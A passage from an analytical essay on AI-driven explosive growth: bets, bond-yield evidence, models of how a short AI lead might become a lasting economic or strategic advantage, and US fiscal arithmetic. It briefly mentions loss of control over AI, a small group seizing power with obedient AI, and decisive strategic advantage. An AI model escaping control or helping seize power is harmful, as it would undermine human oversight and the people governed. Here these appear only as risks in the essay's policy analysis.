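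Moll could win the bet even if growth went well past 10 percent. Five years of 12 percent growth would raise GDP per person by 76 percent without triggering a payment. Anthropic's extreme scenario, in which GDP growth reaches 15.4 percent, would almost exactly meet the bet's threshold after subtracting population growth.

The economist who posted the terms in Marginal Revolution's *A Big Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026) thought both sides were sincere, and would side with Moll. Others may have joined the bet since. EconoTimes' *AI Economy Roundup Spotlights 15% GDP Per Capita Bet and Growth Outlook* (2026) reported Moll's stake as $80,000, double the earlier figure, and named Dwarkesh Patel and the economist Robin Hanson on opposite sides.

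An older wager has the same odds but a longer deadline. According to Bet On It's *Explosive Growth Bet*, Matthew Barnett bet Ted Sanders in 2023 that world output or world energy use would rise by 30 percent in a single year before 2043. Including energy was sensible because a robot economy would need power even if GDP measured it badly. They set the stakes in shares of a stock index fund, so the payment would probably be larger if the economy had boomed.

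A prediction-market contract listed on Robinhood's *US real GDP growth in 2033* pays a dollar if growth that year is 6.1 percent or more, and it cost 9 cents. Taken literally, that price implies a 9 percent chance, and the chance of 10 percent growth must be lower. The price may be too high, because a trader who thought the true chance was 3 percent would have little incentive to correct it. Betting against the contract would tie up 91 cents for about seven years for an expected profit of 6 cents. The contract covers only 2033, though, while MacAskill's side of the bet can win in any year until then.

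### What interest rates imply

Far more money is at stake in the bond market. In 2023, the economists Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and Zachary Mazlish argued that if investors expected AI to bring very fast growth, long-term interest rates would already be high. (Halperin later helped write the survey by Karger and colleagues.) Their test starts from a standard equation:

*r* = *ρ* + *θ* × *g*

Here *r* is the real interest rate (the rate after inflation), and *g* is the expected yearly growth of consumption per person. The parameter *ρ* (rho) measures impatience, or how much people prefer a dollar's worth of consumption now to the same amount a year later. The parameter *θ* (theta) measures how quickly the value of an extra dollar falls as people get richer.

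At 10 percent growth, incomes double about every seven years. People who expect that have little reason to save and good reason to borrow against their future income. They can't all borrow at once, so the interest rate has to rise until enough of them are willing to lend.

Suppose *ρ* is 1 percent and *θ* is 1, which means that doubling someone's consumption halves the value of an extra dollar to them. With growth of 2 percent, the real interest rate is 1 + 1 × 2, or 3 percent. With growth of 10 percent, it is 11 percent. If *θ* is 2, the rates are 5 and 21 percent.

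Fear of extinction should raise interest rates too, because people who expect to die soon have no reason to save. Low rates are therefore evidence that investors expect neither fast growth nor extinction. Share prices are harder to interpret, since fast growth raises future profits but also raises interest rates, which makes those profits worth less today.

The US government sells bonds whose payments rise with consumer prices, so their yields are real interest rates. At the end of 2025, these bonds yielded roughly 2 percent over ten years and 2.5 percent over thirty. Investors who were sure of 10 percent growth within the next few years would not have lent at those rates.

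The yields are much weaker evidence against a moderate chance of fast growth. The table uses the same values as the example, with *θ* equal to 1, and assumes that growth either stays at 2 percent for 30 years or jumps to 10 percent after the first ten years.

**Thirty-year real interest rate for different chances of fast growth**

| Chance that growth jumps to 10 percent | Interest rate |
|---|---|
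| None | 3.0 percent |
| 10 percent | 3.3 percent |
| 20 percent | 3.6 percent |
| 50 percent | 4.7 percent |
| Certain | 8.3 percent |

A 20 percent chance of fast growth raises the interest rate by only 0.6 points. The bond is worth most to its owner if growth stays slow and people are poorer, so that possibility largely determines its price. A 0.6-point change is easy to miss among the other things that move interest rates. In 2022 alone, the 30-year real yield rose by about 2 points as the Federal Reserve fought inflation.

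The yield has risen by roughly another point since Chow and his colleagues first published their argument in early 2023. If AI were the whole cause, the same calculation would put the chance of fast growth at about one in three. But government deficits and borrowing to build data centers could also have raised the yield, and there is some evidence against the AI explanation. *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (2025), by Isaiah Andrews and Maryam Farboodi, found that long-term bond yields typically fell after major AI model releases in 2023 and 2024 and stayed lower for weeks. Under the test, yields should have risen if each release made investors expect faster growth.

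One possible reason is that *g* in the equation stands for the prospects of a typical saver. If AI's gains go mostly to the owners of a few companies, the economy can grow quickly while most people worry about their jobs and save more, which pushes rates down. The historical link between growth and real interest rates is also weak, and economists disagree about *θ*.

Another objection is that the investors who set bond prices may not have thought much about AI. Chow and his colleagues can reply that anyone who knows better can borrow long-term at today's rates and profit when they rise. But the rise could take ten years, and few fund managers can lose money for that long and keep their jobs. The profit would also come when the winner least needed it, as with the bet.

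### Forecasting without a precedent

More debate doesn't seem to bring superforecasters and AI experts closer to agreement. In 2022, as Asterisk recounts, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 89 superforecasters and 80 AI experts how likely the world economy was to grow by more than 15 percent in a single year before 2100. It shared their arguments and rewarded them for predicting the other group's answers. The superforecasters' median fell from 5 to 2.5 percent, while the experts' stayed at 25 percent. In a follow-up, 22 people each spent 20 to 80 hours studying the other side's case and still didn't converge.

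Asterisk's explanation is that the arguments on both sides are weak, so people reasonably keep the beliefs they started with. These come from a lifetime of evidence, very little of it about AI. American output per person has grown by about 2 percent a year since the late nineteenth century, even as electricity, cars and computers spread, and anyone who starts from that record needs a lot of persuading that AI will raise growth sharply. But over several thousand years, growth was close to zero until the Industrial Revolution raised it more than tenfold, and someone who starts from that longer record will find a second jump easier to believe in.

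Superforecasters earned their reputation mostly on questions that resolved within a year or two and had many precedents. That record is good evidence that they can forecast next year's growth, but weaker evidence that they can forecast growth in an economy where machines can do all the work, because no such economy has existed to test forecasts against. AI experts know the technology better, but they have no comparable record on GDP, and many own shares in AI companies.

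In *The Great Inflection?*, a 2023 debate in Asterisk, the participant who doubted explosive growth still gave it a 10 to 20 percent chance once AI had spread through the economy, while his opponent gave it 65 percent. Growth in 2030 will be the first serious test of the survey forecasts. A rate of 5 percent that year would be well below what the insiders predict but twice what the median economist expected.

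## Models of two competing economies: when a short lead lasts

Even with growth of 10 percent or more, the leader's relative advantage stops widening once its rival grows at the same rate. Suppose two blocs of countries produce 60 and 40 units of output and both grow by 5 percent a year. After 20 years they produce 159 and 106, and the larger is still 1.5 times the size of the smaller.

Growth that speeds up as an economy gets larger has a different effect. Tom Davidson explores it in Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), an essay he calls speculative. He argues that once AGI and robots can do all work, investing in more of them adds a feedback to those an economy already has, and growth accelerates. He illustrates it with the equation

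*Y*(*t*) = *Y*₀ / (1 − *k* × *Y*₀ × *t*)

Here *Y*₀ is output at the start, *t* is the number of years since then, and *k* is a constant. In this model, an economy's growth rate at any moment is *k* × *Y*, so an economy twice as large grows twice as fast. The table applies the equation to the same two blocs, with *k* set to 0.001.

**Two blocs under accelerating growth**

| Year | Output of larger bloc | Its growth rate | Output of smaller bloc | Its growth rate | Ratio |
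|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 6 percent | 40 | 4 percent | 1.5 |
| 10 | 150 | 15 percent | 67 | 7 percent | 2.25 |
| 15 | 600 | 60 percent | 100 | 10 percent | 6 |
| 16 | 1,500 | 150 percent | 111 | 11 percent | 13.5 |

The larger bloc reaches a singularity eight months later, but the ratio widens well before then.

Automating all work isn't enough to produce this pattern. Under the earlier formula *sA* − *d*, two fully automated economies with the same saving rate, technology and depreciation rate grow at the same rate whatever their size. The pattern also requires growth to rise with size, most likely because a larger economy can pay for more research.

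The two blocs in the table also follow the same path at different points. The smaller one reaches an output of 60 after eight years and four months, and it stays exactly that far behind in time. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who later led the AI 2027 scenario, illustrates this kind of lead with two cars in his *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* (decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to take over the world). If two identical cars accelerate onto a highway three seconds apart, the distance between them grows, but the second car remains three seconds behind.

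So we can work out what a short lead is worth under Davidson's equation. If two equal economies start down the same path at different times, the ratio between them is

ratio = 1 + lead in years × leader's current growth rate

With a lead of eight months, the leader's economy is 7 percent larger when it is growing at 10 percent a year, 20 percent larger at 30 percent, and twice as large at 150 percent. The lead widens without further effort by the leader, but at the growth rates Amodei predicts, an eight-month lead gives about the same advantage as it did under ordinary growth.

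### Outgrowing the rest of the world

Davidson asks whether a country could come to produce more than 99 percent of the world's output without attacking anyone. He considers four objections, each of which adds a condition.

Countries trade, so the relevant size is that of the trading bloc. The United States produces about a quarter of the world's output. If every country got the technology at once and the others traded among themselves, their bloc would be three times as large as the American economy and would outgrow it. A country therefore needs more than half of world output to outgrow the rest. Davidson thinks the United States could pass that threshold because Britain's share rose eightfold during the Industrial Revolution, and a comparable rise would take the American share to about 70 percent.

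Britain had generations to do this. To go from a quarter of world output to half, the United States economy would have to triple relative to the rest of the world's. If other countries grow at 2 percent a year, that takes between 14 and 15 years at 10 percent annual growth, or four and a half years at 30 percent. Doing it within eight months would require growth of about 430 percent a year. The United States and its allies already produce more than half of world output, so an alliance is a much more realistic candidate than a single country.

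No country makes everything it needs, either. The Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the most advanced chips, and if America were cut off from it, America would have to rediscover how to build them. Davidson imagines that a sudden end to trade cuts output everywhere to a third of its previous level. A country with more than half of world output would still have more than half, and it could use the threat of ending trade to negotiate better terms, or separate gradually. He expects output that doubles every year, or even every week, to make up the losses soon.

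That reply depends on extremely fast growth. An economy that has lost two thirds of its output recovers in 19 months if it doubles every year, but in eleven and a half years if it grows at 10 percent. No elected government would choose the slower recovery. Equal losses on both sides are also only an assumption, and the side with the suppliers that are hardest to replace would lose less.

Davidson finds copying the most convincing objection. Countries behind the frontier can adopt technology without inventing it, which is how Japan and China grew much faster than the United States for decades. A leader could try to guard its inventions, but its companies would want to sell them. Buyers could then distill an AI they have access to, or take apart a robot to learn how it works.

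American companies would have a strong incentive to sell AI labor abroad because it is worth most when combined with factories and workers, most of which are outside the United States. Davidson expects American AI systems to tell German workers how to use German factories to build new kinds of robot. The robots would be in Germany, where they could build more robots. American companies might collect much of the profit, but the output would count toward German GDP and the German government could tax it. To prevent this, the US government would have to be willing to block its own companies' most profitable exports.

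The last objection is that forming a bloc sets a precedent for splitting it. If 51 people out of 100 can form a bloc and leave the other 49 behind, then 26 of the 51 can do the same later, so the members might prefer not to form the bloc at all. Davidson thinks that a shared ideology could hold a bloc together, and that a single country has less to fear because its government can stop part of its economy from breaking away.

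He thinks a country or bloc could outgrow the world if it had more than half of world output, accepted lower output for a time, and made a large, coordinated effort to stop copying. He is unsure whether anyone would make that effort. He thinks the most likely case is that the United States and its allies extend their controls on chip exports to outgrow authoritarian countries. He also considers a small group that takes power in a coup and uses obedient AI to run the government.

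A temporary lead might also become permanent if the leader used it to claim resources that nobody owns yet. Less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the Earth, so whoever first collected the rest could stay ahead even after everyone had the same technology. But a country would gain more than its existing share only if the race in space were winner-take-all, and the machinery for such a race is far beyond what a government could build in eight months.

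The Forethought essay also has a calculation for a lead of nearly that length, in which an AI company has nine months before a rival catches up. If the company starts with $1 trillion of machines and buildings, it would have to double them every month to pass the $400 trillion that the rest of the world owns. If they doubled once a year, as Davidson expects early on, the company would have $1.7 trillion after nine months. He later added that faster doubling was more plausible if a burst of software progress had already taken AI well past human level.

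### How fast a rival can copy

At present, rivals copy AI quickly. Caixin Global (2026) reported in April that Stanford's AI Index put the performance gap between the best American and Chinese models at 2.7 percent. The lead of four to nine months is a better guide because it measures time rather than test scores, but both figures are small given how unequal the resources are. According to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on computing power in 2025 as the Chinese companies MiniMax and Zhipu combined. Samm Sacks of Johns Hopkins University called the gap "narrow and fragile" in an interview for Chan and Castillo's *As the world debates the risks of AI* (2026).

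A November report by the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) found that much of China's apparent progress rests on capabilities extracted from American models, and that American firms help supply the training data. The committee wants tougher measures, so it has a reason to stress extraction. But tilmanr and Schaeffer list similar channels, such as Chinese developers buying practice environments for training and using American models to help with their own research. If these accounts are right, the gap is narrow partly because American companies leave the channels open.

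The committee also found that American businesses already use Chinese open-weight models widely, because they are cheap and nearly as good. Other countries can use them too. If the American government kept its AI from the rest of the world, it would leave customers to China, and the excluded countries would still have capable systems.

Kokotajlo disagreed with Davidson about how much copying would help followers once progress became very fast. To copy a foreign product, people buy it, take it apart, work out how it was made and set up their own production, all at human speed. If AI made the leader's progress 100 times faster, six months would bring 50 years of ordinary progress. Copying would still take followers as long as it does now, so each copy would be obsolete before it was finished. Kokotajlo also argued that fewer secrets would leak, because AI systems would replace the employees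 whom foreign spies now recruit.

Davidson answered that the followers would have AI too, and that if AI speeds up design, it should speed up copying at least as much, since a copier starts with clues. Kokotajlo agreed that this would hold if both sides had equally good AI, but he was thinking of the months when one side had better AI. Davidson then granted that a six-month lead during a software explosion might be worth a thousand times as many researchers, each thinking four times as fast, and that copying could then be too slow.

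They still disagreed about what comes next. Davidson thinks software progress may slow down while industry still has years of expansion ahead, which would give the followers time to get equally good AI and build their own factories. Kokotajlo expects software progress and industrial expansion to overlap, so that by the time a rival has comparable AI, the leader may already have more than half of the machinery that matters for further growth. Physical capital would probably have to double in less than three months soon after the software explosion for that to happen, which is hard to believe for the first generation of factories because of how long they take to build.

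Kokotajlo's point about speed matters little at 10 percent growth. If a follower copies everything the leader does with a one-year delay, its output is 9 percent lower than the leader's when the leader grows 10 percent a year, and 50 percent lower when the leader doubles every year. Copying at an ordinary human pace is good enough at 10 percent growth, but nearly useless in a world that moves 100 times as fast.

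His *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* also retracts an earlier argument that short leads would tend to last, because that argument treated a lead in ideas as a lead in time. If the leader is 30 secret ideas ahead and each side finds 10 a year, the lead is three years. If each side later finds 100 a year, the same 30 ideas are a lead of less than four months. The leader would then need 300 secret ideas to stay three years ahead, which is hard when most of its progress comes from discoveries that everyone can use. Shared discoveries speed up both sides equally, so the time between them shrinks. A lead can survive faster progress only if the leader produces most of its progress itself and keeps it secret.

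### RAND's model of a lasting lead

Copying a model doesn't give a country the data centers to run it or the businesses that know how to use it. In *Decisive Economic Advantage*, Sytsma (2026) therefore models three gaps between a leader and a follower: technology (how good each side's AI is), deployment (how much work each side has its AI do), and hardware. He defines a decisive economic advantage as a lead that economic feedback widens until the follower can no longer restore balance. He doesn't claim that such a leader could force other countries to do anything.

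Each gap is the natural logarithm of the ratio between the two sides. On this scale, zero means that they are equal, 0.69 that the leader has twice as much, and 4.6 that it has 100 times as much. With *x* for the technology gap, *z* for deployment, *h* for hardware and *y* for income per person, and with letters simpler than Sytsma's for the constants, the gaps change each year by

*dx*/*dt* = *p* × *x* + *b* × *z*

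*dz*/*dt* = *c* × *x* + *q* × *z*

*dh*/*dt* = *m* × *y* + *u* × *h*

The constants *p*, *q* and *u* describe how each gap changes by itself. A negative value means the gap closes, as when the follower copies the leader's technology. If *p* is −0.14, for example, the technology gap halves about every five years. A positive *p* means better AI speeds up AI research so much that the technology gap widens even without a contribution from the rest of the economy.

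The other constants describe how the gaps affect each other. Using AI widely produces experience that improves it (*b*), and better AI leads more businesses to use it (*c*). Higher income pays for more hardware (*m*). If the leader wants to use more AI than its hardware allows, the shortage limits deployment, and learning depends on *h* instead of *z*.

A brief lead lasts if these forces outweigh the ones that close the gaps. When hardware is plentiful, the gaps widen if *p* + *q* is above zero or if

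*b* × *c* > *p* × *q*

Suppose the technology and deployment gaps would each shrink by about 20 percent a year on their own, so that *p* and *q* are both −0.2 and their product is 0.04. If *b* and *c* are both 0.1, their product is 0.01 and the lead fades. If *b* and *c* are both 0.3, their product is 0.09 and the lead grows, even though the follower keeps copying. Sytsma calls this loop the development flywheel.

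When hardware is scarce and investors respond quickly, the condition becomes

*b* × *m* > *p* × (*u* + *m*)

Here the leader spends its extra income on hardware, which lets it use more AI and learn more. With *p* and *u* at −0.2 and *b* at 1, its highest value in the model, this loop sustains itself once *m* exceeds 0.033. In Sytsma's calibration, that corresponds to spending roughly 3 percent of GDP a year on AI infrastructure. His range for *m* runs from 0.003, based on worldwide cloud spending in 2025, to 0.1, which he likens to wartime mobilization. At the bottom of that range, the loop can't sustain itself with these values of *p*, *u* and *b*, so whether a country's lead lasts could depend on how much of its income the government puts into data centers and power.

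### What the simulations found

Nobody has measured most of these constants, so Sytsma ran the model 4,000 times with random values for them. He gave the leader an outside advantage in technology, deployment and hardware for 3, 6, 12 or 24 months, after which the advantage faded. He ran each case both with capital that adjusts quickly to new opportunities and with capital that adjusts slowly, and tracked the gaps over 20 simulated years.

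**Results after 20 years, as a share of runs**

| Length of lead | Gap closes (fast capital) | Gap widens, but stays below 100-fold (fast capital) | Income gap reaches 100-fold (fast capital) | Income gap reaches 100-fold (slow capital) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 20.4 percent | 33.8 percent | 45.8 percent | 38.8 percent |
| 6 months | 20.2 percent | 27.0 percent | 52.8 percent | 44.8 percent |
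| 12 months | 20.6 percent | 22.8 percent | 56.6 percent | 45.6 percent |
| 24 months | 21.6 percent | 16.4 percent | 62.0 percent | 58.4 percent |

This result looks alarming because a lead of only three months ends in total dominance in nearly half of the runs. With a hundredfold gap, a leader that put 10 percent of its income into hardware each year would spend as much on hardware in one year as the follower produced in ten. In the runs where the gap widens but stays below a hundredfold, the leader is only about 30 percent richer after 20 years, so there are few outcomes between near-equality and dominance.

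These shares are not probabilities, because most of the divergence follows from the ranges Sytsma chose for the model's constants. He drew *p* evenly from −0.30 to 0.50, so 62.5 percent of the draws are positive, and his ranges for the other constants guarantee that the gaps widen in every run with a positive *p*. The result is therefore weak evidence of how likely self-reinforcing progress is.

The hundredfold gaps depend even more on whether *p* is positive. Of the 2,024 runs that reach one, 1,942, or 96 percent, have a positive *p*. About 2,500 of the 4,000 draws should be positive, so roughly 78 percent of runs with a positive *p* end in a hundredfold gap, compared with 82, or about 5 percent, of the other 1,500 or so. Someone who accepts the rest of the model but gives self-reinforcing progress a one-in-five chance would get a hundredfold gap about 20 percent of the time, compared with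 about 50 percent across all 4,000 runs.

The top of the range is partly a guess. Sytsma starts from AI software that doubles in efficiency every six months and assumes that automated research would make this progress four times as fast. He also assumes that half of software progress matters for technology in general, and that a quarter of the extra speed remains as a gap after copying. Multiplying these gives 0.53, which he rounds down to 0.5. If a tenth remained instead of a quarter, the top of the range would be 0.21, and only 41 percent of values drawn uniformly from the range would be positive.

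How the model uses this number is a more serious problem. The calculation assumes that only the leader has automated research, which is true only during the lead, but the simulation keeps the feedback going for all 20 years. The model also treats 0.53 as a rate at which the technology gap compounds, when it is the amount by which the gap would grow each year. Used as a yearly amount, it would make the leader's technology about 40 percent better than its rival's after eight months, which is a large advantage but far smaller than a hundredfold one.

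Compounding also explains why the length of the lead matters so little. Considering the technology gap alone, if the leader starts with AI that is about 10 percent better (*x* = 0.1), the gap reaches a hundredfold within 20 years when *p* is at least 0.19. If the lead is eight times as long, *x* starts at 0.8, and *p* still has to be at least about 0.09. The longer lead therefore changes the outcome only when *p* falls between these two values, which cover 13 percent of Sytsma's range. This is close to the 16-point difference in the table between leads of 3 and 24 months.

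At the top of the range, the same small lead would compound into a ratio with more than 950 digits, so the equations can't hold that far. Sytsma notes that if catching up became easier as the gap grew, the gap would become very large but stay finite instead of growing without limit. The model also assumes that AI can replace human labor completely and that nobody loses control of it. It leaves out third countries and alliances, so Davidson's objection about trade applies here too.

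How fast the gap opens matters as much as how large it becomes. When progress reinforces itself, the leader takes about ten years on average to become 100 times as rich as its rival. Sytsma's plainer summary, also called *Decisive Economic Advantage*, gives about three years for the fastest cases and a median of about 14.5 years when the gap comes from deployment and hardware alone. For the gap to reach a hundredfold in ten years, the leader's economy has to grow by a factor of 1.58 relative to its rival's every year. If the leader grew at 10 percent a year and its rival at 2 percent, a hundredfold gap would take 61 years.

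Even the 20-year version requires the leader to grow about 26 percentage points faster on average. Sytsma's Agent World reached roughly that advantage only by 2045, and only with research almost fully automated.

### What a follower can do late

Sytsma also tested whether the follower could still prevent a hundredfold gap after the leader had become five times as rich. One response, which he calls full-stack denial, restricts the leader's access to advanced computing and the supplies it needs to expand. The other, ecosystem containment, uses technical standards and government purchasing rules to keep the leader's AI out of third countries.

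**Share of hundredfold gaps that the follower avoids by year 20**

| Response | When technology reinforces itself | When it does not |
|---|---|---|
| Weak denial | 3 percent | 30 percent |
| Medium denial | 6 percent | 68 percent |
| Strong denial | 12 percent | 93 percent |
| Strong containment | 1 percent | 19 percent |

In the self-reinforcing cases, even strong denial delays the hundredfold gap by only about 1.3 years on average. Earlier denial works better, and strong denial at the earliest point Sytsma tested prevents about a quarter of these gaps. Denial is much more effective where the gap comes from deployment and hardware, because it can break the loop in several places, but that result comes from only about 80 runs.

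The weak effect in the self-reinforcing cases is also largely an assumption. Medium denial lowers *p* by 0.04 and strong denial by 0.06, while the average positive draw is 0.25, so most of these runs still have a positive *p* after the follower acts. A blockade that stopped the leader from getting new chips might lower *p* by much more, but we can't estimate how much from the model.

It is harder to see how China, the likely follower, would carry out such a policy. Full-stack denial closely resembles the restrictions that the United States and its allies already place on China's access to chips and chipmaking machines, which they can impose because they control the supply. China could restrict exports of minerals that chipmakers need, but it has no comparable control over advanced chips. If it fell behind in the way the model describes, it would have fewer economic ways to slow the leader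 than the simulations assume, and so more reason to consider an attack.

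## Budget arithmetic: what a government could buy with the growth before the lead ends

In Sytsma's model, whether a lead lasts can depend on how much the leader spends on data centers, so the amount and timing of the revenue a government gets from fast growth matter. If a $30 trillion economy grows by 10 percent in a year instead of 2 percent, it ends the year producing $33.0 trillion annually instead of $30.6 trillion, a difference of $2.4 trillion. The US federal government collects about 17 percent of GDP, so its revenue ends up $408 billion a year higher. But output rises gradually, so the gap averages only about half its final size over the year, and the government collects about $200 billion extra in that time.

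The 17 percent is close to the latest revenue share. The Congressional Budget Office expected revenue of $5.6 trillion, or 17.5 percent of GDP, for the fiscal year that ended in September (*The Budget and Economic Outlook*, 2026). Actual receipts were lower, at $5.4 trillion, partly because the government had to refund $145 billion in tariffs after losing a Supreme Court case (BNN Bloomberg, *U.S. fiscal 2026 budget deficit rises to US$1.99 trillion*, 2026).

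CBO's outlook puts defense spending for the year at $885 billion and net interest on the federal debt at $1.04 trillion. An extra $200 billion is less than a quarter of the defense spending and about a fifth of the interest. CBO's defense figure covers only the money that Congress appropriates each year. The U.S. Treasury's *Monthly Treasury Statement* (2026) uses a broader measure and lists $804 billion for the first ten months.

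**Gains from growing at 10 instead of 2 percent, for a $30 trillion economy**

| Time at 10 percent | Extra annual output by the end | Extra annual revenue by the end | Extra revenue collected so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | $0.6 trillion | $98 billion | $12 billion |
| 8 months | $1.6 trillion | $267 billion | $88 billion |
| 1 year | $2.4 trillion | $408 billion | $200 billion |
| 2 years | $5.1 trillion | $865 billion | $830 billion |
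| 5 years | $15.2 trillion | $2.6 trillion | $5.9 trillion |

After two years of 10 percent growth, the extra revenue nearly equals the defense budget, and after five years it exceeds the federal deficit. Faster growth can't fully make up for a shorter lead. One year at 30 percent would bring in about $680 billion, which is less than two years at 10 percent would.

### Taxes when the income goes to machines

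The table assumes that revenue grows as fast as GDP, but it might not, because American taxes fall mainly on wages. In CBO's figures, individual income taxes and payroll taxes provide 82 percent of federal revenue, and corporate taxes only 7 percent. The top federal tax rate is 37 percent on wages, 21 percent on corporate profits and 23.8 percent on long-term capital gains (Axios, *Don't count on AI to fix America's deficit problem*, 2026). Retirement accounts and charitable endowments also shelter much of the country's capital from tax.

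Companies pay less than these rates suggest. CBO's figures imply that corporate taxes take about 11 percent of domestic profits. If all $2.4 trillion went to companies and they paid 11 percent on it, annual revenue would rise by about $270 billion instead of $408 billion, and the government would collect about $130 billion during the first year. It might collect even less, because American law lets companies deduct the full cost of new equipment in the year they buy it, so a company that spends all its profits on AI chips may owe almost nothing.

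John Iselin and Ryan Nunn of the Yale Budget Lab estimated this effect for a milder boom, in which GDP grows by 3.3 percent a year. TaxProf Blog's *How Potential AI Futures Would Play Out in the Current Tax System* (2026) quotes their finding that federal revenue would be up to $216 billion higher in 2030, and that the gain would be about twice as large if labor kept its 2026 share of income. CBO expects a deficit of $2.2 trillion in 2030.

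ITIF, a technology policy think tank, argues in *AI Is Not Going to Reduce Labor's Share of Income* (2026) that worries about AI eroding tax revenue are overblown. It calculates that at ordinary growth rates, the labor share would have to drop from 57 to 52 percent in a single year to push revenue below the previous year's level. By the same method, the share would have to drop by about 9 points in a year when the economy grew by 10 percent. The method overstates the revenue loss because it subtracts the tax on lost wages without adding any tax on the profits that replace them. ITIF is therefore probably right that revenue would still rise. Its claim that the labor share will hold up is weaker, because it relies on evidence from past technologies, which left most tasks to people.

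Over a longer period, the shift could make wage taxes nearly useless. Korinek and Lockwood (2026), in *Public Finance in the Age of AI*, show that the most a government can raise from labor approaches zero as capital's share of income approaches 100 percent. *Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) gives their formula as

maximum labor tax revenue / GDP = (1 − α) / (1 + ε × (1 − α))

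Here α is capital's share of income, and ε measures how much the taxable labor base shrinks when taxes rise. If ε is 0.5 and capital receives 40 percent of income, the maximum is 46 percent of GDP. If capital receives 80 percent, the maximum is 18 percent, about what the federal government now collects from all its taxes. Reaching that maximum would take a 91 percent tax on wages.

Korinek and Lockwood would move to taxes on consumption as labor's share of income declines. If AI systems eventually produced most output and used much of it themselves, a government would have to tax AI capital directly, and in a simple version of their model the best rate is about 4 percent a year. A consumption tax would raise little for a government with a short lead, because fast growth requires AI's owners to reinvest a great deal, and the tax doesn't cover what they reinvest. A 4 percent tax on $5 trillion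 of chips, data centers and robots would raise $200 billion a year, but Korinek and Lockwood warn that taxing such equipment too early would discourage people from building it. They would rather tax rents, which are profits beyond what is needed to make an investment worthwhile.

Other proposals are smaller. *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (2026) lists several, including a 10 percent surcharge on what customers pay for tokens (the fragments of text that models process) and a 3 percent levy on revenue from models, an idea from Amodei. For that levy to raise $200 billion, AI companies would need $6.7 trillion in sales. The Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank, says the AI tax base is too small and too elastic to raise much. If AI added $2.4 trillion to annual output, the base would no longer be small, but it could still be elastic, since companies can invest less or move profits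 abroad. Elasticity is a bigger problem for countries that only import AI.

A government could pass a new tax and begin collecting it before the lead ends. Congress passed the 2017 tax law seven weeks after it was introduced in the House, and companies pay estimated taxes every quarter.

### Interest and borrowing

Fast growth would probably raise interest rates, and the United States has a lot of debt to refinance. About a third of the debt held by the public, more than $10 trillion, matures within 12 months (Ma 2026, *U.S. debt interest payments hit $3 billion a day and jumped 8%*). The ten-year Treasury yield has already passed 5 percent, above CBO's forecast of 4.1 percent.

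Suppose $10 trillion of debt matures evenly over the year and the government borrows another $2 trillion to cover its deficit. On average, $6 trillion of debt carries the new interest rate that year. Each percentage-point rise in rates adds $60 billion in interest, so a rise of a little over 3 points would use up the $200 billion. Under the standard equation linking growth to interest rates, with *θ* equal to 1, going from 2 to 10 percent growth raises rates by 8 points, which would cost $480 billion. That estimate is probably too pessimistic, because growth and interest rates have been only weakly linked in the past and investors may not see the boom coming. Even so, a government could easily lose money in the first year of a boom.

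Harris, Mehrotra and Overcash (2026) found in *Can AI restore fiscal sustainability in the US?* that a once-in-a-generation rise in productivity could reduce the annual deficit from roughly 6 to 2 percent of GDP within ten years. *AI's $2.2 trillion deficit fix is already half fake, economists say* (Bove, 2026) puts the gain at $2.2 trillion in 2036. More than half of that could be lost to higher interest rates, the shift from wages to profits, support for displaced workers, pensions for people who live longer, and an AI arms race. A government in such a race, though, would want some of the money for weapons anyway.

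Part of the projected improvement may not happen. World Commerce Review's *How the rise of AI matters for fiscal policy* notes that much of it depends on policymakers spending differently than they have in the past.

But a government can borrow before the revenue arrives. The United States borrowed $1.99 trillion in fiscal 2026, ten times what a year of fast growth would bring in. If output stays at its higher level, the government would collect an extra $408 billion a year, enough to pay 5 percent interest on $8 trillion or 8 percent on $5 trillion. The debt is now about as large as GDP, so the government could also borrow an extra $2.4 trillion during the year and end up with the same ratio of debt to GDP as at 2 percent growth.

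Borrowing can't make more goods available. Over the first year, the economy produces about $1.2 trillion more than it otherwise would have, but much of that may be software and office work, which can't be converted into submarines. A government that borrowed an extra trillion would compete with companies for the same chips, turbines and electricians. During a short lead, money therefore limits a government less than the time it takes to build things.

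### From capability to power

*Superpowers and AGI* (August 2026), a report from the Washington think tank CNAS, assumes that AGI is imminent or already exists and examines how it would change the competition between the United States and China. Its main point is that AGI would not automatically make a country dominant. The government would have to apply it to specific valuable tasks, and it would have to be cost-effective compared with other ways of doing them. CNAS thinks applying AGI this way could sometimes prove unworkable.

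It describes five ways in which AGI could change the balance of power: faster economic growth and greater productive capacity, influence over the information people see, new military capabilities, loss of control over the AI, and political effects at home and abroad. Only the first has to raise GDP before a government can use it. Loss of control would hurt the leader first, because the leader would have the most advanced systems.

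CNAS also warns that AGI may not arrive as a distinct, observable event. A government may therefore not know that its lead has begun. If the government takes three months to be sure, it will have lost more than a third of an eight-month lead before it orders anything.

### What it could buy, and how soon

The table lists the main options with rough costs and says whether each would have an effect within the lead.

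**Possible uses of a lead**

| Use | Rough cost | Time to take effect | 3-month lead | 12-month lead | 24-month lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New data centers | $45 billion per gigawatt | 1 to 2 years | No | A few | Yes |
| New chip plants | Tens of billions each | 3 years or more | No | No | No |
| New types of weapon | Often tens of billions | Almost 12 years | No | No | No |
| More of an existing weapon | Varies widely | 1 to 3 years | No | Mainly drones | Drones and some munitions |
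| Support for displaced workers | $42,000 per person | Weeks | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| AI access for allies | $24 billion a year for 100 million people | Days for access, years for growth | Access only | Access, early gains | Some growth in rich countries |
| Payments to the rival | $330 billion a year for 1 percent of GDP | 1 to 2 years to negotiate | No | Unlikely | Possibly |
| Six-month pause for safety | $1.2 trillion a year in later output | At once | Uses up the lead | Uses half the lead | Yes |
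| No special use | None | At once | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| AI itself for government work | Whatever it would otherwise produce | Weeks for software, years for hardware | Software | Software | Software, some hardware |

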